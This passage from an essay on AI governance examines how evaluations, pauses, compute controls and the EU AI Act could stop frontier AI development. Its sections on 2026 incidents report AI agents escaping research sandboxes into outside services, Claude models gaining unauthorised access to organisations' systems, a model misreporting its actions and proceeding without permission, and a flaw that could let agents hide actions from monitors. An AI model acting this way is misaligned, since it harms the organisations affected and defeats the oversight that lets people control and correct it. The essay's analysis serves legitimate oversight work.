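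Estimates within the range are also very uncertain. In January METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the best models of the time. A model with an estimated horizon of eight hours could have a true horizon of four or sixteen. In March METR (2026) discussed a modelling mistake. Correcting it had reduced recent models' results by up to 20%. A 20% correction would lower a model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9.6, which is below a 10-hour limit, without any change to the model.

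The choice of tasks matters even more than these errors. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work. A model that could handle a ten-hour programming task might therefore manage only a 6- to 15-minute task when using a computer this way.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic, and its sample of human testers too small and biased, to show much about real ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws partly on OpenAI's own figures to object that models do much worse on messy real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Those tasks and models differ from the ones METR measured in June, but a model could easily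 reach a threshold of, say, eight hours on one task set and fall short of it on the other.

Developers may also distort the result by training on similar tasks. The post *how to game the metr plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that mattered for the leading models of 2025, and that the topic of each was public. A developer could improve its score just by training on those topics, perhaps unintentionally. One reader replied that six years of results and similar trends in other data still supported METR's finding of rapid progress. This is a good defence of the overall trend, but a legal trigger needs an accurate result for one particular model.

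METR has since added far longer tasks to its tests, and some that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's report on the November update, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but people have to judge the answers, which gives a developer more to contest than when a program marks each answer right or wrong. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

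Eventually a model may score too high on tests of dangerous capabilities for its developer to cite a low score as evidence of safety. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described this problem in January 2025. Developers had been arguing that their models were too weak to be dangerous, and Lawrence Chan of METR expected the argument to shift to whether countermeasures could contain a dangerous model. A regulator would then have to test safeguards, which would require the very large number of failure-free trials that 3/n implies.

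### When one model's failure stops several developers

A failed test normally stops only the model that failed. But if one developer discovers a dangerous capability, its rivals may be about to produce the same one. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which all of them would stop:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model and the development and release of similar ones.
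3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with outside help.
5. Developers resume once they reach a safety threshold.

The pause would also cover access to similar models already in use and the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for resuming might be higher than the one that triggered the stop. They don't specify where to set either threshold or which models count as similar, so it's unclear how much work a failed test would stop.

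If one developer's failed evaluation also halts its rivals, the halt works like strong regulation for the developer whose model failed, but is closer to a pause for the rivals, because good results on their own models would not exempt them.

Joint stops make false alarms more disruptive, because one mistaken result halts every developer. Suppose five developers each test two models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a danger. Each developer would face about a 10% chance of a mistaken stop every year if a failure stopped only the developer concerned, and about a 40% chance under the joint scheme. The scheme also gives developers reasons to cheat, since a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a stop to hold back its competitors, and one that is behind might want a stop so that it can catch up.

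Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme: one is voluntary, one is an agreement between developers, one has a single auditor test every developer's models, and one is a legal requirement. The agreement between developers could breach competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back products. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. American courts may not accept public benefit as a defence if they find the agreement anticompetitive.

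Developers could reduce the risk by committing separately, without discussing it with each other, or by having the shared auditor tell them about a failed test. Under the legal requirement, a regulator would tell other developers about the failure and decide when work could resume. The stop would no longer depend on an agreement between competitors, though Alaga and Schuett expect such a law to take time and attract lobbying.

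### Who runs the tests

Developers know their models best and can test them at any stage, including before outsiders know they exist. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed its own early evidence about Astra. But a developer that loses money when its model fails a test has a reason to choose easy tests or make little effort to draw out the model's capabilities, so its own tests are more convincing as evidence of danger than of safety. If a stop wouldn't also hold back the developer's rivals, a regulator could sensibly accept the developer's report of a failure as grounds for one, but require an outside test before giving permission.

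An outside check can add evidence to a company's own assessment of its AI, as it did recently at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company planned to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time its AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe its models had reached that point. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

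That estimate is just below the company's line, but its interval extends well above the line. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that the company had already crossed it. The two assessments don't necessarily contradict each other, because METR's figures ran to October and included newer unreleased models. But when an estimate is this close to the threshold, a small difference can change whether the company is judged to have crossed it.

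But outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the published report. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the same terms. METR understood the review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report to be a check for confidential information, and said it had not changed its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

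A law could correct this by guaranteeing access and letting evaluators send their full results to the regulator. It would also have to address how evaluators are paid, because an evaluator that a developer chooses and pays may lose business if it fails too many models. The regulator could instead assign the evaluator and collect the fee itself. Developers have begun to admit outsiders without a law, but they can withdraw access they granted voluntarily. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI is allowing some form of embedded evaluators.

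Government testers could have legal powers to demand access and would not depend on a developer for income. But many governments lack the skills to test AI systems. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance. A government can also want a particular result, for example to protect a national company.

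In Alaga and Schuett's legal version, an outside auditor runs the tests and recommends whether the developer may resume, and a regulator decides. The government therefore doesn't need a large laboratory, and the power to stop work stays with an authority that answers to the public. The regulator would still need enough expertise to notice poor elicitation or an unsuitable task set.

The regulator would also have to check that the released model is the one the auditor tested. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released differed from the one outside evaluators had examined beforehand. An auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights, and the company whose computers run the model can check that the released weights match it. If the developer trains the model further, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the regulator has to decide whether the model has changed enough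 to require a new test.

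## Stopping training and internal use

In late September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned as its next leading model. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model did not always tell users the truth about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI could still develop the underlying base model, which it hoped to give more reinforcement training and use to build later models.

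To halt development, a government would need a rule that applies before release, either to training or to the company's own use of the model.

### What a ban on release leaves running

Some dangerous models are never intended for release. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to a research model that it had begun training with reinforcement learning in May or June and never meant to offer to the public. A law that required tests only before release would not have covered that model.

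Internal use also matters because developers use their models to build the next ones, as OpenAI does with its research agents. Suppose a new model lets researchers do three months' work in two. If a government delays its release for six months, the developer can make nine months' progress, perhaps using computers that would otherwise have served customers. Outside researchers, who might have found the model's faults, can't use it during the delay.

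A ban on release slows development indirectly, because sales help pay for training. A company with older models still on sale and plenty of investors' money can go without a new release for much longer than a newcomer with a single product.

Existing rules leave much internal use unregulated. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. The bills before the US Congress differ on whether to include internal use.

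### Permission to train

Under Belfield's phased scheme, the government would act before a model exists. Developers would first notify it of large training runs, and in a final phase they may need its approval. The safety case for a run would cover the model's expected abilities, the developer's security arrangements and its testing plans, and outside assessors could comment on it. Belfield compares the final phase to the permission that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

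A regulator deciding whether to approve training has no finished model to test, so it has to rely on forecasts from smaller or earlier models and on what it can check about the developer. Approval would therefore be stronger evidence about the company's precautions than about the model. Belfield also expects independent evaluations throughout training, which would let the regulator stop a run partway through if the forecasts proved wrong.

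The precautions could themselves halt AI development. Belfield cites a scale from RAND, a research organisation, with five levels of protection against the theft of a model. He wrote that in September 2024 no AI company met the third level, which is meant to keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff. If approval had required that level at the time, no frontier developer could have trained a new model until it had improved its security. Such strong regulation would have been a de facto moratorium, though any developer could have ended it for itself by spending enough on security.

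Belfield would enforce the scheme through the supply of chips. A company that refused oversight could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run. Auditors would also receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. In one method he describes, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be in use for an unreported run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's work stays private. Under the scheme, the authorities should halt a run that breaks the rules, and might penalise the developer and the data centre.

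*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes building limits into the chips. One mechanism caps how many operations a chip can contribute to a training run. Another is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a current licence. A third lets chips exchange data quickly only within a fixed group, which makes it hard to assemble them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. A worldwide register would track who owns the chips, and governments would control exports and production. Some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready to use.

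Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works for the campaign group PauseAI, call their design a "Compute Pause Button". The same equipment could serve a licensing scheme, which would be strong regulation if the regulator renewed chip licences for approved developers and a pause if it renewed none.

### Smaller runs and better algorithms

All these rules depend on the size of a training run, so better algorithms weaken them. Suppose an ability takes C operations to train today, the legal threshold is T, and the amount needed halves every h years. The ability slips under the threshold after:

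t = h × log₂(C/T)

If C is 8 × 10^26, T is 10^26 and the amount halves every year (invented figures), it falls to T in three years. From then on, the regulator would have to halve the threshold every year to keep covering models with the ability. Each cut would bring in smaller developers, including many whose models posed no danger.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. They suggest that experts revise it regularly using broad capability tests, and lower it whenever a model matches earlier results with less computing power. They also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. But the tests can detect a more efficient model only after someone has built it, so the first such model may escape the limit. Setting the limit this way also relies on tests that can miss unknown dangers, which a compute limit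 was supposed to avoid.

Later training causes a different problem. Suppose the law requires approval when a model's total training exceeds 10^26 operations. A developer adds 6 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement training to a base model that took 9.5 × 10^25. The total is now over the limit, so the developer needs approval because of a stage that makes up about 6% of the training. If the base model had taken only 5 × 10^25, the same reinforcement training would need no approval, even if it taught the model to break into banks' computer systems.

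| Rule | When progress comes from later training | When progress comes from better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | The notice describes a base model whose abilities later change | A dangerous run may be too small to report |
| Risk assessment before training | The forecast goes out of date with each new round of training | The developer never has to write one |
| Approval before training | Permission for the first run may cover later ones that nobody assessed | The run needs no permission |
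| Limits in the chips | Several smaller jobs may each stay under the cap | Capped chips can produce a more capable model than before |

Auditors who see only that chips are in use may also struggle to tell reinforcement learning from serving customers, since both involve running the model repeatedly.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by requiring permission each time a developer gives a model more freedom, whatever the size of the run. OpenAI now has an internal version of this rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, practical work by staff, and release, and a model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. A law built this way would catch a small but dangerous model when staff wanted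 to start using it, but would still need to cover dangerous research before then.

### Brazil's order to Meta

A regulator has halted one kind of AI training by restricting the data used for it. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. The ANPD objected that Meta had told people too little, had made it too hard to refuse, and was using children's data without enough protection. It set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta disobeyed.

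The ANPD lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to a compliance plan. Under the plan, Meta would notify its users, give them and people without accounts a simpler way to refuse, and leave out data from users under 18 for the time being.

The order was strong regulation because it applied to one company and one source of data, and Meta could meet the exit condition by changing its own conduct. It shows that an authority can order a stop to training under its existing powers and lift the order about two months later. But it did not halt Meta's AI development. Meta could still train on other data, and it released its Llama 3.1 models that July. Data law would be poorly suited to controlling a dangerous capability for the same reason, since a developer can often teach a model to write attack software without using personal data.

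### What developers have promised

With no law requiring companies to stop training, governments have relied largely on the companies' own promises. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it covered provided for halting development as well as deployment if the developer's safeguards could not manage the risks. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed OpenAI's early policy for setting separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

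By the end of 2025 twelve companies had published such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored them that December against 65 weighted criteria. These cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who makes the decisions. They adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For example, a framework should name a measurable sign of danger and the safeguard that must then be in place, and commit the company to pausing if it cannot provide that safeguard.

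Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The assessors worked at SaferAI, and one had led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark, so other experts might have chosen different criteria or weights. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do.

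The finding on pauses depends less on the scoring, because anyone can check the wording of the companies' frameworks. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risks against those of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. A company with a framework like this could continue training after a bad test result without violating its commitments.

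Legal backing may not make companies' frameworks less vague. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories to supply a framework. But if the law punishes companies for breaking promises without specifying what they must promise, they have an incentive to promise little.

A company can withdraw even a clear promise to pause. In February 2026, two months after receiving the highest score, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Alexander's surgical pause, in which a careful company uses its lead to work on safety. But two evenly matched companies with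 this policy would both continue development, even if each had decided that its safeguards were inadequate.

### The stops of 2026

Developers nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer and autumn, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

| When | Developer | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Frontier models running in research clusters with tools that could execute code or reach the internet | Case by case, under new controls |
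| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement training of the latest models intended for deployment | After two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement run | Restarted on 28 August under new requirements |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement environments | After several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |

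OpenAI described its August measures as preparation for more capable models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company insisted they were not simply a reaction to the break-in. Fortune adds that the break-in also reached four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Under the new rules, if the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts several teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That is a substantial expense, but monitoring lets the company stop one suspicious run while the others continue.

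Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's halt, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), covered the riskier training environments, so other training could continue.

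OpenAI's September pause covered more of its work. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and queried a public chatbot, the company stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, including in research. The pause did not cover GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI treated its decision to cancel that model's release as a separate case.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both activities resumed on 1 October. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They reached the live internet in several ways, using previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. OpenAI fixed the problems and barred internet access during training. It said it had found no route to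 the internet that agents could easily exploit without its monitors detecting them.

The exit condition was demanding, since passing it meant withstanding attacks by the kind of system OpenAI wanted to contain, but OpenAI chose the test and judged the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published several vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

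Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter condition for future training, that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. New abilities can appear at each level of training, so evidence from an earlier model may not apply to a newer one.

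卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. The training team writes the case, and a colleague outside the team looks for holes in it and writes a dissent. After the training team responds, senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

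This is approval regulation inside a single company. It addresses one complaint about the 2025 frameworks by naming the jobs of the people who can refuse. But all of them work for the company that wants the model, and the company can change the procedure as easily as Anthropic changed its pledge. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It had also called for California to update its law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training. A legal duty to monitor would be harder to drop, but it would not by itself give the state power to stop a training run.

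All of these stops ended within weeks. They show that a large developer can halt frontier training and restart it without severely damaging its business, which weakens the claim that any interruption is impractical. They are much weaker evidence of what a company would do if the repair took a year, or if a competitor were about to overtake it.

### Who outside the company can stop it

Rosenbacke and colleagues found that no frontier laboratory had described anyone outside the company who could stop its work. They ask every developer to say publicly who inside can refuse, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An adequate answer needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Companies may also answer that they have never tested a stop. OpenAI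 can point to real stops, but it carried them out itself.

Under their proposal, independent supervisors would work inside each laboratory, paid from a shared fund so that no company pays its own supervisors. The supervisors could block a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents operate outside an isolated environment. A contract could give them this power before any law does. The authors add that the power would need legislation to last, since a company could end the supervision by ending the contract. They concede that the theories they draw on do not prove the measures would work.

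They would also publish how long each model generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a developer starts a new generation every four months and a full review takes six, it will start the next model before anyone has finished checking the last. A slower review would not be treated as proof of danger, but each developer would have to state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step. A developer could then keep working by clearing its backlog of checks, but would have to wait if it ignored unanswered questions.

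On 16 November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models during training and internal use, though with narrower powers. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will place six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they would not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo's main power under these terms is to publish its findings, which may embarrass OpenAI into stopping a training run, but Apollo cannot require it to stop.

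An outsider with power over one company would still leave its rivals free to continue. OpenAI addressed this problem in a post summarised by *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted article of 1 December. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would help show when a model had reached a threshold. Because it measures the model itself, it could reflect progress from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has left open where that threshold would lie and how a developer would pass. If no developer could pass, all the participating companies would have to stop at the same point.

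## Powers to stop AI systems in laws already in force

The checks that OpenAI proposed would bind only the companies that agreed to them, but in the European Union the AI Act already gives the European Commission legal power to take a frontier model off the market. The Commission acts through its AI Office. National authorities enforce the Act against most other AI systems, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

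The Commission's power to stop a general-purpose model is a blocking power. A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission has to act if it wants the model stopped.

### From a question to a recall

| Step | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it, and require the developer to give access |
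| Request for measures (Article 93) | Require the developer to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's *Article 91* page says that each information request must state its legal basis, its purpose and what the developer has to supply. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the independent scientific panel that advises it.

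According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may require new safeguards when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, even though a recall costs the developer far more than an extra safeguard. In practice the Commission would probably want an evaluation first, since EU law requires its measures to be proportionate and a developer could challenge a recall based on weak evidence.

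The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for misleading answers or for refusing access to its model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office will usually hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it requests measures. The developer can offer commitments there, which the Commission can make binding. A company may therefore be able to avoid a recall by promising a repair.

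Article 93 does not specify how a withdrawn model can return to the market, so the Commission would have to write the conditions into its request or agree them with the developer. A withdrawal would cover only the EU market. A developer might withdraw the model everywhere to avoid running a separate European service, but the law would not require it to.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that another limit is that providers can say they have fixed the fault, or have shut down one model and moved to another. He would like regulators to spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem. Such a safeguard could affect a developer's work more than a withdrawal, since a company can lose a product in Europe and carry on training as before.

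Models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Two models from the same company can therefore be under different obligations.

### Models still in testing

The AI Act's power over development is uncertain because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Nobody has yet established whether it applies when a test meant to stay in a laboratory accidentally reaches the real world, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

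The Commission told Soares that the duties beginning with pre-training last until the model is retired. These duties are easiest to apply to a model that its developer eventually sells in Europe, since the Commission can then ask how the company managed risks during training, and much harder to apply to a research model that never goes on sale.

A Commission official has offered a narrower reading. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Under this reading, the Commission could act only after containment had failed. It could then punish the failure or demand better precautions for future tests, but it could not have ordered the developer to stop the test.

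*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who think the research exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The available measures support his description, because a company cannot withdraw a model that it never put on the market.

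*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model may fall under the Act even if it is never released to the public. The Act's preamble gives this view some support. It exempts a model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for other people and do not affect anyone's rights. A model that sorts a company's holiday requests should therefore be exempt, but one that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial product might not be. Writing code for new products is the kind of internal use that matters most for the speed of AI development.

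The Commission may not need to settle all of this to bring a case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the Commission's plans, that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then concern how the companies ran their research, whether or not the Commission could have halted it.

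### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

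When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October Constantin, citing Euronews, wrote that the AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily to be insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that the AI Office sent more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had filed reports but the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had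 learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

A regulator cannot quickly stop an activity that nobody has told it about. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The power to recall a model would have been of little use to the Commission during the months when it had no report of the incident.

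Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not before January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far. The Commission has therefore used the first step in the table and publicly threatened the third. It has not restricted, withdrawn or recalled any general-purpose model.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks its legal powers are adequate but the AI Office needs political backing, money and technical staff to use them. The record is consistent with his view but too short to show whether the Commission would withdraw a popular model if the company and the American government objected.

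### What the code of practice adds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than Article 93 on development. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks to be acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must act before proceeding. It may need to add safeguards and reassess the risks, and it may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model.

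The developer makes this judgment using risk levels it defined in advance. Suppose two companies run the same test of cyberattack skills, and both their models succeed on 60% of the tasks. One company has written that anything above 50% is unacceptable without stronger safeguards, and the other has set its line at 70%. Under their own rules, the first company must stop until it has stronger safeguards, while the second may continue.

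The AI Office can question the more generous line. The code asks developers to justify their risk levels and allow a safety margin. Signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, but they do not have to wait for its approval. The code is still firmer than the phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks, such as "may consider" pausing, because a signatory that judges a risk unacceptable has promised not to proceed.

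The force of that promise depends on its connection to the Act. According to Arab48, the code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the law and does not replace it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Meta declined to sign when the code came out. A company that does not sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks, but can choose another way to show that it has done so.

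The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but the code has no separate penalties. If a signatory kept training after finding an unacceptable risk, the Commission would have good evidence that the company had failed to reduce the risk as the Act requires. The company could reply that the Act does not mention halting training, or that the research exemption applied. The clearest European commitment to stop development therefore depends on the developer's own judgment, and the Commission could enforce it only indirectly.

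### Practices the AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, bans certain practices without a prior evaluation. The list in National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* includes social scoring, AI that manipulates people, systems that read the emotions of employees or pupils, indiscriminate scraping of facial images, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. A company cannot make social scoring lawful by showing that its system scores people accurately. Most of these bans cover uses of AI, so they do not stop anyone from training a general-purpose model.

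On 2 December 2026 two more prohibitions took effect, on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider may not sell a system intended to generate such material. A provider also may not sell a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it without significant modification, unless the system has reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this. Being able to generate the material does not by itself break these rules.

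An image generator that makes such pictures on request is therefore illegal if its maker has done little to prevent them. The same generator may stay on sale if it has good filters and a working process for correcting misuse. William Fry, an Irish law firm, adds that a provider would struggle to rely on its terms of use alone. For general-purpose tools, this red line works like strong regulation, because the provider can meet the condition by improving its safeguards. Authorities must still decide how many trials without a failure show that a safeguard is reliable.

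### California and New York

American states require developers to disclose their risks but give officials little power to act on what they learn. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, notify the state of critical safety incidents, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

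This California law does not give anyone the power to block a release. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own framework, but developers need no licence that could be revoked and do not have to achieve any particular test result. A developer could publish its report on the morning of the release without waiting for an official to read it.

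California's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed to have a way to shut it down. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a developer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

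New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar ban. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the 2026 amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the act with rules modelled on California's.

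The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, the state can penalise a developer but cannot keep a model off the market.

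Illinois has followed with a law of its own, SB 315.

The California and New York laws could still indirectly contribute to a stop, because a company that breaks a published promise to halt risks a fine. But the fines are tiny compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

### China's test before launch

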